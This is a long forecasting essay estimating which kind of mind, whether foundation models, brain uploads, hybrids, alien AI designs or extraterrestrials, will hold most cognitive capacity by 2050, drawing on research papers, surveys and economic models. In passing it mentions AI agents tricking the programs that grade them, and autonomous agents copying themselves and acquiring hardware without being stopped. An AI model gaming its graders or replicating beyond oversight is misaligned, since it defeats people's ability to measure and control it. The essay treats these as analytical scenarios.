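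Medical experiments with language models show the same problem. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, while those with only their usual resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Under the removal rule, a team that does worse than its AI alone has no joint gain to credit to any member.

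These experiments used models that are well out of date, and most set short tasks with known answers, which favour the AI. People would probably add even less to newer models on such tasks. But people still contribute a great deal to open-ended work. For example, OpenAI's researchers credited humans with every core idea they named behind GPT-6 Astra. To support the case for hybrids, the gain from combining people with AI would have to last until 2050 and depend on a direct link to the brain.

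An experiment by Bean and colleagues, first released in 2025, suggests where a better link might help. They tested almost 1,300 members of the public on medical scenarios. The language models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using the same models did so in less than 35%. Some left out important symptoms, and others didn't act on a correct suggestion. Both are failures of communication, but a faster connection would have done little to prevent them, because the users didn't know which symptoms mattered or which suggestion to trust.

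## Assessing alien minds, artificial and extraterrestrial

Evidence about artificial alien minds has almost no bearing on extraterrestrial ones, and vice versa. An artificial one could come from any laboratory that found a sufficiently new design, while an extraterrestrial one would have to reach the solar system by 2050 or already be here.

### The space of possible minds

The philosopher Aaron Sloman argued that no single line divides things with minds from things without. In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (Sloman, 1984), he proposed studying the many combinations of mental abilities and the software-like designs that could produce them. "Clearly there is not just one sort of mind," he wrote (quoted in *The Book of Minds*, Ball, 2022). *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) covers extraterrestrials, every way of building AI, and biological minds that could have evolved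 but never did.

The space of possible minds is enormous. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats every mind as software and concludes that there are infinitely many. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, considers only designs that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. There are about 2 to the power of a trillion of those, so any claim that all minds do something has that many chances to be false. He concludes that two AI designs could be less alike than a person and a petunia, so "AI" is not a natural group the way "human" is.

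This is a good reason not to assume that an unfamiliar AI would think like a person, but it is a poor guide to which kinds of AI are likely. Developers choose designs that they know how to train, that run on chips they can buy, and that do the work customers want.

Language models already qualify as alien minds by one standard. In *The space of minds*, Karpathy calls them humanity's "first contact" with non-animal intelligence. Evolution shaped animals to survive, while training shapes language models to imitate text, solve set problems and please users. He adds that the models have roots in human writing. Under the classification rule, they are still foundation-model systems, however strange their behaviour.

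### What would count as a new design

An artificial alien mind, unlike a foundation-model system, does most of its thinking without a large neural network trained on broad data. It could still use a large network trained in another way. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, learned chess, shogi and Go in 2017 by playing against itself, knowing only the rules. It can do nothing else, so it adds almost nothing to the world's cognitive capacity. But a general system that learned in the same way, in simulated worlds without human text or images, would be an artificial alien mind even if it ran on ordinary chips.

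Evolutionary search can produce much stranger designs. In the 1990s, the engineer Adrian Thompson used it to configure a reprogrammable chip to tell two tones apart. The best circuit relied on some parts that had no wired path to its output, apparently through subtle physical effects in the chip. But evolution has to test every candidate, which takes seconds for a tone detector and could take far longer for a mind that has to manage a month-long project.

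New hardware would not by itself make a mind alien. Neuromorphic chips imitate some features of the brain, such as neurons that use energy mainly when they fire. Intel's Hala Point, a neuromorphic computer released in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses, and draws up to 2,600 watts. About 1,400 of these computers would have as many synapses as a low estimate for one human brain, and would draw up to 3.7 megawatts. Nobody knows how to program them to do a person's job. If engineers used them to run a language model, the result would be a foundation-model system on unusual chips. Chips containing living neurons count as hybrids.

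Quantum computers are even less likely to host a separate kind of mind by 2050. They offer very large speed-ups for a few problems, such as factoring numbers and simulating molecules. The known speed-up for searching through N possibilities is smaller, because a quantum computer needs about √N steps where an ordinary one needs N. If each quantum step took a million times as long, the quantum computer would be faster only for searches of more than a trillion possibilities. A foundation model could use a quantum computer as a tool for suitable problems and still do most of the thinking itself.

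A million cooperating copies of a language model are still foundation-model systems, although such a collective can seem like a new kind of mind, especially if no single agent is in charge. A collective would be alien if its abilities came from its organisation, as an ant colony's largely do. A forecaster could test this by replacing the agents with much simpler programs while keeping the same rules for communication. If the collective could still do most of its work, the language models were not essential.

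### Do different systems learn the same thing?

If very different training methods led to similar minds, the range of competent minds would be much narrower than the range of possible ones. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that neural networks are converging in this way. Their claim is about representations, the lists of numbers that a network uses to encode an image or a sentence. Each list works like a position on a map, with some inputs close together and others far apart. To compare a vision model's map with a language model's, they did the following:

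1. They took 1,024 images from Wikipedia, each with its caption.
2. For each image, they found the ten other images that the vision model placed nearest to it.
3. For each caption, they found the ten other captions that the language model placed nearest.
4. They counted how many of the ten neighbours matched, divided by ten, and averaged the results.

Identical neighbours would score 1, and chance would give about 0.01. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, even though the two kinds had learned from different material. Huh and colleagues think both are approaching the same statistical model of reality. They suggest this happens because fewer representations work as a model takes on more tasks, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions.

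The highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two matching neighbours in ten, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is strong agreement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, questioned how much of the agreement is real, showing that some similarity measures rise automatically as networks get wider. Taking the best match among all pairs of layers also favours deeper networks, which have more pairs to choose from. The researchers estimated chance similarity by shuffling which caption went with which image. After they corrected for it, the correlation between language ability and one measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly place the same things close together, but that there is little evidence that their overall representations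 are converging. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction itself can remove signs of overall convergence, so the question remains open.

The score also depends on the size of the collection. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) increased it from 1,024 items to 15 million, and the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With few images to choose from, both models may match a car with another car because nothing closer is available. With millions, the vision model may choose a car in the same pose while the language model chooses a caption about the same make. Pairs of models of the same type didn't show this drop. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

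They also found that the trend towards closer agreement levelled off for recent language models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean*, think poor captions partly explain this. When they used detailed captions written by people, language models with better scores on a general knowledge test again agreed more with a vision model (correlation 0.66). Agreement was not significantly linked to mathematical skill. The best vision and language pairs scored above 0.3 for agreement, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same type.

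Some of the similarity may have little to do with learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity score of 0.864 for untrained language models and 0.612 for trained ones. Network width can inflate this measure, but it can't explain the gap, because training doesn't change a network's width. The more likely cause is that the models had similar architectures.

None of these experiments tests an artificial alien mind. The models learned from pictures and text that people made or selected, so they might agree because they share a human source. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that convergence could also come from developers' preference for humanlike systems and for designs that suit existing chips. A better test would compare today's models with a capable system that has never learned from human material, but no such general system exists.

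Complete convergence would also do little to protect foundation models' lead. Huh and colleagues point out that methods can reach the same representation with very different efficiency. If a new design learned the same representation at a hundredth of the cost, companies would have a strong reason to switch to it.

### Comparisons with brains

Huh and colleagues also cite evidence that artificial networks resemble brains. In a typical experiment, people look at images or read text in a brain scanner, and a network processes the same material. Researchers fit a formula that predicts the brain activity from the network's activity, then test it on new material. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), if the Platonic hypothesis is right and brains share the same representation, larger models should match brains better, and so should models trained on more tasks or on both images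 and text.

Gröger and colleagues note that a formula with many adjustable values can predict well even when the network isn't brainlike. The choice of similarity measure can also change which network seems closest to the brain.

We can make a more detailed comparison by examining how information moves through a language model. According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes in the brain run at once without our awareness, and we become conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) reported a similar arrangement in Anthropic's Claude models.

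Gurnee and colleagues used a tool called the Jacobian lens to study a language model. For each layer of the model, it measures how small changes in activity affect the words the model will produce, immediately or later, averaged over a thousand texts. This identifies the concepts the model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. They call the part of the model's activity made up of these concepts the J-space.

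Researchers looked for concepts that the model could report, and found that it could also hold them in mind on request, reason with them and use them for many different tasks. Most of the model's processing happened outside the J-space. In one experiment, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model was reading a Spanish passage. When they asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, but it could still continue the passage in Spanish. When they suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

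The J-space only partly resembles the brain's workspace. The brain keeps a thought active by passing signals around in loops, while the J-space appears during a single pass through the network. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compare the J-space's roughly 25 active concepts with the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory. Later analyses suggest that the 25 form about six coherent ideas. The sudden all-or-nothing entry seen in brains has not yet been fully demonstrated in the J-space. The lens misses most concepts that need more than one token (the word or part of a word that a model processes as a unit), and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently reproduced some of the findings on another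 model.

Nobody built a workspace into these models, so its appearance is some evidence that flexible reasoning favours this arrangement. But the models learned from text by people whose own brains probably work this way. The researchers also began with a theory of the human mind, and a tool for finding named concepts could easily miss organisation with no human counterpart. The result makes today's models seem less alien, but it can't show how a mind with a different origin would work.

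### Bounding the chance of an extraterrestrial mind

Nobody has data on how often extraterrestrial minds reach other planetary systems, but a forecaster can still put an upper limit on the probability by dividing the event into three conditions that must all be true. Other civilisations exist, a mind from one of them is in the solar system by 2050, and that mind has more cognitive capacity than any category of mind from Earth.

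For the first step, the best starting point is *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the huge number of stars and the lack of any sign of aliens. People often estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying factors such as the share of planets on which life begins. The paper shows that using a single best guess for each factor hides much of the uncertainty.

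In their example, nine factors are multiplied together, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for each gives one civilisation per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion, so an empty galaxy seems practically impossible. If you instead draw each factor at random, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because a few very small factors are enough to make life rare.

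"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" puts the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at between 53% and 99.6%, and in the observable universe at between 39% and 85%. These estimates use ranges meant to reflect scientific uncertainty and take into account the absence of visible aliens. They depend heavily on a judgement of how hard it is for life to begin, which nobody can yet measure.

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Robin Hanson and colleagues assume that intelligent life has to pass several very unlikely steps, so most of it should appear much later in the universe's history than we did. They explain our early appearance by supposing that some civilisations expand at great speed and leave no room for newcomers. Fitting this model to Earth's history and to the lack of visible expansion, they estimate that we would meet such a civilisation in roughly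 200 million to 2 billion years. If the meeting were equally likely in any year of a period that long, the chance of it happening in the next 24 years would be between one in 80 million and one in 8 million. The model could easily be wrong. For example, if planets around small, long-lived stars can't support complex life, we did not appear early and the model has less to explain.

Human history gives a much looser limit that needs no astronomy. Suppose that aliens arrive openly at some constant but unknown rate, and that none did so in 5,000 years of written records. A simple estimate of the chance in the next 24 years is 24 ÷ 5,024, or about 0.5%. Using the Earth's whole 4.5-billion-year history would give about one in 190 million, but that calculation is biased because humans would probably not exist if aliens had taken over the planet long ago.

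The chance that an extraterrestrial mind will hold the most cognitive capacity by 2050 is probably very small. Sandberg and his co-authors put the chance that the galaxy contains another civilisation at 0.4% to 47%. If, for illustration, such a civilisation has a 1% chance of having a mind here by 2050, and that mind has a 10% chance of holding the most capacity, multiplying the three figures gives a chance of between one in 250,000 and one in 2,100. Even if the 1% were 10%, the upper figure would be only about 0.5%. The calculation should also allow for people running a program received in a message, since under the classification rule that mind would count as extraterrestrial even though no spacecraft had arrived.

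### What searches have missed

An extraterrestrial visitor would probably be a machine. Steven Dick, in *Cultural Evolution, the Postbiological Universe and SETI* (2003), argued that any long-lived civilisation would improve its own intelligence when it could and eventually replace biology with something better. In *Alien Minds* (2015), the philosopher Susan Schneider added that a society might need only a few centuries to go from inventing radio to creating artificial minds. Most civilisations we could encounter would be far older than that. Both arguments generalise from human technology, and humans haven't completed the change. They also don't make aliens more likely to exist. But machines could survive very long journeys, and a small one could wait unnoticed for millions of years.

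How small a machine mind could be depends on its energy efficiency. A machine that matched all human brains combined, at the brain's own efficiency, would give off about 164 gigawatts of heat. A sphere would have to be about ten kilometres across to radiate that much at body temperature. If the machine instead worked at Landauer's limit, the minimum energy for erasing a bit, and erased one bit per operation, it would need only about 23 kilowatts. A sphere less than four metres across could radiate that at the same temperature.

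Searches of the solar system have not been thorough enough to rule out small alien probes. *On the Likelihood of Non-terrestrial Artifacts in the Solar System* (Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu, 2012) concluded that such probes would probably have gone unnoticed. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has photographed much of the Moon in enough detail to show objects a few metres wide, but people have checked only part of the archive for artefacts. In the early 1980s, astronomers searched the stable points in the Earth–Moon system with telescopes and found nothing. Radio telescopes detected no artificial signal from 'Oumuamua, the first known interstellar object to pass through the solar system, but that does not rule out a silent probe.

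Surveys have found most near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, but most of these appear only as points of light, and coverage is much worse for small objects and the outer solar system. The lack of any known alien artefact is therefore evidence against large or conspicuous machines, but hardly any evidence against a small, quiet one. The case for a low probability rests mainly on how unlikely such a machine is to exist, to have reached the solar system and to hold most cognitive capacity.

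### How a remainder category misleads

The extraterrestrial case can be a small separate entry in the forecast because it is a definite event whose probability stays low under a wide range of assumptions. The artificial case is much larger and has no clear boundaries. AI research has had one comparable change of design in about 70 years, when learned neural networks displaced hand-written rules. At a constant rate of one per 70 years, the chance of another in the next 24 years is about 29%. If a new design needs five to ten years to spread, the chance of it spreading by 2050 falls to 18–24%. A single past example is weak evidence, and AI doing AI research could raise the rate. A new design would also have to win the largest share of cognitive capacity, but the probability is clearly not as low as one in thousands.

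People tend to give catch-all categories too little probability. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) showed people lists of reasons why a car might not start. When they left some major causes off the list, people should have moved all the probability of those causes to "all other problems", but moved only a small part. A forecaster who has spent weeks studying language models and brain scans could also give too little probability to a design that nobody has described.

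The opposite mistake is to treat the remainder as a single candidate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that foundation-model systems hold 40% of capacity in 2050, and five unrelated new designs hold 9% each. Artificial alien minds then rank first with 45%, although each new design has less than a quarter of the foundation models' share. A forecaster should report both the category's total and the share of its largest member.

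The forecaster also needs to decide which software belongs in the alien category. Payroll programs and route planners do work that once took skilled people many hours, and they contain no large neural network. If each one counts as an artificial mind, the category already has enormous capacity in 2026 from familiar software, and its share could rise for decades without anyone building an unfamiliar mind. Ordinary programs should therefore count as tools of the people or models that use them.

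## Judging which form would grow to the largest share

Arriving first gives a form of mind little advantage unless it can also multiply. Surgeons began trials of implanted brain-computer interfaces in 1998, long before any language model could do skilled work, yet only about 150 people have received one. How far a form multiplies depends on what its work costs, how quickly people can copy it, how fast it runs, how much people want it, whether it can use existing factories and chips, and whether the law allows it.

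### Cost and speed of copying

The software forms differ greatly in what an hour of their work costs. An H100 costs about $25,000, or 57 cents an hour over five years of constant use. In a data centre it draws 1,500 watts, which adds 30 cents an hour at the $0.20 a kilowatt-hour that Shiller uses. The table multiplies the 87-cent total by the number of chips each worker needs. The computing figure for the foundation-model system is only an illustration.

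| Worker | Chips needed | Cost of an hour's work |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation-model system using 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 10 | $9 |
| Upload using 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, if computing is the limit | 1,000 | $870 |
| Upload using 1 petabyte, if memory is the limit | 12,500 | $10,900 |

Cheaper and more efficient chips would reduce all three costs by about the same proportion. By 2050 an hour of an upload's time might cost less than a person's hourly wage, but a foundation-model system could still do the same work for a hundredth of the upload's cost.

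Once the first upload existed, both kinds of software could multiply as fast as chips became available, because copying a file takes minutes. They could also take over chips that companies had bought for other purposes. The other forms multiply more slowly because each implant requires an operation, each robot requires a body, and a child with edited genes takes about 20 years to grow up.

### An economy of copied brains

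The economist Robin Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, gives the fullest model of a population that grows by copying. His "ems" are uploads, and he assumes that they are cheap to make. A firm trains one em for a job and copies it as often as it has work to do. Competition then pushes wages down towards the cost of the hardware. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for each type of job would be

wage = cost of the hardware + (cost of training ÷ number of trained copies) + premium

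where the premium is whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. If training costs $1 million and the firm makes a million copies, each copy has to earn back only a dollar of it. People couldn't live on such wages, so Hanson expects them to retire on investments in the em economy. Their share of the world's wealth would fall even as their total wealth rose quickly.

He estimates that this economy would double every few weeks, compared with about every 15 years today. His essay *Brain emulation economies* (2015) explains why. A modern economy can build machines much faster than it can add skilled workers, so each extra machine adds less output than the one before. In one textbook formula, output is proportional to K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is capital, such as machines and buildings, and L is labour. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 26%. If factories can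 double the workers too, output doubles, and the extra output goes into the next doubling.

The estimate of a few weeks comes partly from how long factories take to produce their own mass in goods, and partly from history. By Hanson's figures, the economy doubled every 250,000 years when people foraged, every 1,000 years when they farmed, and every 15 years under industry. The doubling time fell by a factor of 250, then by about 67. Another drop in that range would shorten it to between three weeks and three months.

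Two past changes are weak evidence for a third. Recent chip production is more direct evidence, since ems would need hardware. Even in the current boom, the AI computing power added each quarter has doubled only about every nine months. Hanson could reply that ems would supply the engineers chip makers now lack, but production would still have to grow far faster.

Hanson expects a typical em to think about 1,000 times as fast as a person and to cost about 1,000 times as much to run as an em at human speed. Since 1,000 ems at human speed could do the same amount of work for the same money, running faster adds no capacity by itself. Speed helps when each step of a job has to wait for the one before, as in managing a project. Short-lived copies called "spurs" do most of the work in his model. A spur starts with everything the original em knows, does a task that might take an hour, and then ends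 or retires.

### What carries over to other software

Most of this mechanism doesn't require a scanned brain. A developer can train a foundation model once, spread the cost over every copy, and end each copy when its task is finished, much as companies already do with coding agents. Competition between suppliers should also push prices towards the cost of the hardware. The same explosive growth would follow only if the software could do nearly every job, because any work that still needed people would slow the growth.

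Hanson's description of em society carries over much less well, because he infers how ems would behave from how people behave. According to a 2016 critique on the economics site Econlib, his details may be wrong even for ems, because employers would choose whom to copy and would probably choose humble workaholics with little personal life. This objection affects predictions about the ems' culture but not their growth, since employers would find such workers at least as attractive as the ems Hanson describes.

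The prediction that uploads would take most jobs depends on Hanson's assumption that other AI would be less than halfway to human level when uploads appeared. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he estimated that at past rates of progress other AI would need two to four centuries to match people in a typical subfield. The assumption now looks wrong, because foundation models already do skilled work and nobody has emulated a worm. In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson also allows that an economy dominated by AI might come from emulations or from "more alien forms".

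He also argues that ems could succeed after other AI had taken many jobs. He points out in *Why Age of Em Will Happen* that old technologies often survive alongside new ones, as walking and building with wood have. Artificial software currently has an advantage over brains because its hardware keeps improving. Uploads would run on the same hardware, so they could win back the tasks that brains do better. He accepts that this argument would be much weaker if one team suddenly invented a system better at almost everything, which he considers very unlikely.

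But equal access to hardware doesn't help much if an upload needs a hundred times as much of it. To make up for that, uploads would have to be far better than other software at a task, or be the only minds that could do it. Hanson also says his scenario would still be pretty relevant if uploads earned only 10% of the world's income, which is a weaker claim than that they would hold the largest share.

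### Estimating demand use by use

Shiller estimates how many digital minds people would want, by considering 16 uses that range from virtual friends and tutors to employees, researchers, robot nannies and military drones. For each use, he works as follows:

1. He estimates when a good enough product will appear, if it ever does.
2. He estimates the number of potential customers and how fast that number will grow.
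3. He estimates what fraction of them will buy at first, how quickly the fraction will rise, and where it will stop.
4. He multiplies by the number of products each customer has, and by the share of those products that are person-like enough to count as minds.
5. A computer draws random values from all these ranges many times and records the results for each year.

The estimate for robot pets includes a 50% chance that no viable product ever appears. If one does, it is expected around 2028 to 2032. The potential customers are 5–25% of the world's pet owners. Between 0.25% and 2% of them buy one at first, and that share eventually levels off at 10–30%.

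Adding up the uses gives a median of 1.34 billion digital minds in 2050 and a mean of 12.1 billion. The two differ so much because some uses might need either no person-like minds or enormous numbers of them. Suppose one use has a 40% chance of needing 10 billion minds and a 60% chance of needing none. Its median is zero and its mean is 4 billion. Shiller's virtual researchers and employees follow this pattern, and they contribute heavily to the mean, as do characters in simulations. Personal assistants, virtual friends and partners in pretend play make up most of the median.

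The median is probably too low even on Shiller's own assumptions, because he adds up the medians of the separate uses. If three unrelated uses each have a 40% chance of producing a billion minds and otherwise produce none, each median is zero, and so is their sum. But the chance that at least one use succeeds is 78%, so the median of the total is a billion. The real error is probably smaller than this example suggests, since people who accept one kind of digital mind may be more willing to accept others.

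Neither total measures machine capacity. Shiller leaves out AI that isn't person-like, and the minds he includes run for very different amounts of time. He assumes that a virtual friend runs for six hours a week, while a virtual researcher does ten years of thinking every year. One researcher therefore does as much thinking as 280 friends. If all 1.34 billion minds ran for as long as a virtual friend, they would supply about 1.1 billion hours a day, or 3% of the 36 billion assumed for humans. If they all ran 24 hours a day, as he assumes virtual employees would, they would supply 32 billion.

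Robots remain a small part of Shiller's totals. An artificial friend mostly needs to talk, which software can do through a phone, so Shiller expects a negligible number of robots built purely for friendship. Nannies and household helpers do need bodies, but they cost more than software and depend on advances in robotics, and nannies must also be safe around children. Many robots would also be inactive most of the day. Shiller assumes a robot pet is active for three hours a day and a household assistant for two. He expects robots' share of digital minds to grow after 2035 as they improve and become cheaper.

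### Minds without human customers

Shiller assumes that people will build digital minds to serve human needs. This fits the present, when companies buy AI chips to sell services or improve their products. It is also why he expects demand for digital companions to level off, since people have only so many hours for friends. Demand for digital researchers doesn't have that limit, because a company might want another million of them even if nobody had time to talk to them.

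The assumption would fail if AI systems could earn money and spend it on more copies of themselves. Shiller includes "free agents", which pursue their own goals, but he expects few because they would be risky and people have no clear reason to build them. His model also leaves out reproduction. If there were a thousand free agents in 2030 and their number doubled every year, there would be about a billion by 2050, compared with about a million if it doubled every two years. Mogensen and colleagues quote a warning from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that the number of digital minds could soon grow exponentially until it met some other constraint.

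That constraint would probably be the supply of chips. Free agents would have to outbid human customers for hardware, and they would need to own or rent it legally or without being stopped. Developers would probably build these agents from foundation models, so any that succeeded would mostly add to the share of foundation-model systems. Relaxing Shiller's assumption therefore raises the possible number of machine minds without favouring another form.

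### How advanced AI would affect the other forms

Advanced AI could do much of the research needed for uploads, implants and new designs, but it could also do the jobs employers might have wanted them for. A forecaster therefore can't estimate each form's chances separately and then multiply or add them as if they were unrelated.

Advanced AI would probably hurt uploads more by reducing demand for them than it would help by speeding up research. *Researcher Returns Diminish* mentions cases in which progress grew roughly with the square root of the number of researchers. At that rate, a hundred times as many researchers would make progress ten times as fast. Brain emulation is such a small field that advanced AI could easily provide that increase, although the laboratory work would still take time. But in Hanson's scenario, the upload population grows because employers want millions of copies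 of their best workers. If other AI did those jobs more cheaply, the main remaining customers would be people who wanted to outlive their bodies, and most of them would need only one upload.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a forecast. Suppose there is a 60% chance of advanced AI by 2040. With it, uploads have a 30% chance of existing by 2050 and, if they exist, a 1% chance of holding the largest share. Without it, those chances are 2% and 20%. The overall chance that uploads hold the largest share is

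0.6 × 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.34%

A forecaster who ignored the connection would average each estimate first, getting an 18.8% chance that uploads exist and an 8.6% chance that they lead if they do. Multiplying those gives 1.6%, almost five times too high.

Better AI would help implants too, by improving the software that decodes brain signals, and people might want implants more if they feared falling behind machines. But as AI got better, less of the work done by a person and a linked machine would depend on the person. Under the removal rule, which credits each part with what it can do alone, the hybrid's share would shrink.

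A new artificial design would gain the most, because AI could help discover it without removing the demand for it. Companies would want it for the same jobs if it did them more cheaply, and it might run on the chips they already had. Even a design that needed its own chips could spread quickly. If sales were steady and chips lasted five years, the new chips would make up half of the chips in use two and a half years after factories fully switched to them.

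Foundation-model systems are the form most likely to grow largest, because they are cheap and easy to copy, and the factories and customers for them already exist. An artificial alien mind is a more serious rival than uploads, robots or hybrids, since it could share nearly all of these advantages.

### Pauses, bans and other brakes

In 2026 some AI developers paused training of their most capable models over safety, and leading figures in the industry called for a slower pace. Pauses of a few weeks or months hardly affect a forecast for 2050. Even starting from Naam's low estimate, the 80% time horizon would reach a working year by 2050 if it doubled every 22 months, or about every 18 months after a five-year halt. The Epoch Capabilities Index implies a doubling every four months, which is much faster. Factories could also keep making chips during a pause, so better software would have more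 hardware to run on when training resumed.

A lasting ban could change the outcome, but nearly every country would have to join. If countries with half of the world's chips froze their stock while the others doubled theirs every two years, the frozen stock would be 3% of the total after ten years. Hanson thinks preventing the mass copying of ems would take strong global coordination and a level of surveillance that is hard to manage. Governments might find it easier to limit chips than copies of software, because one company, TSMC, makes most AI chips.

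Legal rights for digital minds would probably slow uploads more than other software, since a copy of a person has an obvious claim to be treated as a person. A law against deleting copies could make spurs expensive. If cost is proportional to speed, as Hanson assumes, a spur that works for an hour at human speed and then retires at a thousandth of that speed would cost almost nine times as much in its first year of retirement as it did while working. At a millionth of human speed, that year would cost less than 1% as much as the work. The expense of such a law would therefore depend heavily on how slow a retirement it allowed.

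Public support for such laws is mixed. In one survey cited by Mogensen and colleagues, only about a third of American adults accepted or leaned towards legal personhood for sentient AI. In another, 57.4% of respondents supported developing welfare standards for it. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed a global moratorium on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. Companies might respond by making their products less like people. That would reduce Shiller's count of digital minds, but not necessarily machine capacity.

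Progress could also slow without any new law. In one scenario from the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, progress levels off in 2026 because developers run out of good training data, agents learn to trick the programs that grade them, and investors lose interest. The measured abilities of the best models rose quickly that year, but the same problems could still arise later.

A war or other catastrophe that stopped chip production would reduce machine capacity within a few years. Shiller assumes that once chips are five years old, about a third of those still running drop out of use each year. If production stopped at the end of 2040, only about 13% of the newest chips would still be running at the end of 2050. Human thinking doesn't depend on chip production, so humans would hold the largest share again if enough of them survived.

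### If people choose to keep the lead

People could also decide that humans should keep the largest share. Governments would then have to limit how many machines existed or what their software could do. Hiring human teachers, doctors and judges wouldn't be enough, because idle machines that could do the work still count towards cognitive capacity.

The right limit would be hard to know because it depends on how much computing power each AI worker needs. Matching the 36 billion hours a day assumed for humans would take 1.5 billion AI workers running all day. If each needed 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, humans would keep the lead as long as the world had fewer than 15 billion H100-equivalents. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the limit would be 1.5 billion. At Dean's projected 2 × 10¹³, it would be 30 million, which is probably fewer than companies have already sold. A treaty that capped only the number of chips could therefore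 fail because of better software, even if every country obeyed it.

Support for a cap might also weaken with time. A cap could help people who live on wages and hurt people who own shares in AI companies. In Hanson's economy nearly everyone lives on investments, so the longer governments waited, the more of their voters would lose money from a cap.

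## Weighing expert forecasts and their track record

No published survey seems to have asked experts which kind of mind will hold most cognitive capacity in 2050. Existing surveys ask when AI will match people, which research will get it there, or when a machine will first be conscious. A forecaster has to work out what those answers imply about cognitive capacity in 2050 and how far to trust predictions made decades ahead.

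### The closest survey

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad asked 67 people about digital minds, which they defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The respondents included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers and other academics, and seven professional forecasters. The other four claimed no specific expertise. Respondents gave two sets of probabilities for different kinds of system, and the table shows the medians.

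| Kind of system | Could be conscious in principle | Will be the first digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, such as language models | 70% | 50% |
| Brain simulation | 88% | 15% |
| Other, such as neuromorphic or quantum | 85% | 10% |
| No digital mind will ever exist | – | 20% |

Respondents thought a brain simulation was the most likely kind of system to be conscious, but they expected the first conscious system to use machine learning, because machine learning already exists and attracts most of the investment.

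The 15% for brain simulations is about which kind of digital mind comes first, not how much capacity uploads will hold. If machine learning systems never become conscious, the first digital mind could be a brain simulation that appears long after unconscious software has taken over most of the world's work. So someone could consistently give brain simulations a 15% chance of being first and almost no chance of holding the most capacity. The survey also leaves out unenhanced humans, hybrids and extraterrestrials, and its machine learning category could include foundation-model systems, embodied minds and some artificial alien minds.

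The median respondent gave a 20% chance that a digital mind would exist by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Caviola and Saad then asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind was a machine learning system created by 2040, and to estimate how fast digital minds' total capacity for welfare would grow. The median estimates were five years to match a billion humans and ten years to match a trillion.

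A trillion digital minds is hard to reconcile with the supply of chips. One argument in the responses was that a digital mind might need about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the same as a brain. A trillion would need 10²⁷ FLOP/s, or 50 times the higher estimate for all data centres in 2050. The argument relied on computing growing 4.6-fold a year and algorithms becoming three times as efficient. But 4.6-fold is the growth rate of the computing used to train AI systems, and the world's supply of chips has been growing much more slowly. A billion minds would need 10²⁴ FLOP/s, which is much more plausible.

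The sample probably leans towards people who expect digital minds. Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad recruited through digital minds groups, academic networks, AI organisations and their own contacts, and most respondents had some connection to communities that take the subject seriously, such as AI safety or effective altruism. In a separate commentary, they report that Saad gives a 60% chance that digital minds are possible in principle, compared with the median respondent's 90%.

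One comparison suggests that the bias in the dates may be modest. Caviola and Saad cite a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimates were a 25% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2034 and a 70% chance by 2100. Caviola and Saad's own figures are close to these, even though they counted only minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare, a stricter test that should have produced lower numbers.

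### When experts expect AGI

Forecasts of AGI are more common, but their definitions differ greatly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, reports on a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives results from a survey by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast events. The dates for AI researchers come from a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss and AI Impacts documents.

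| Forecasters | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI, in the opinion of more than half the panel | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
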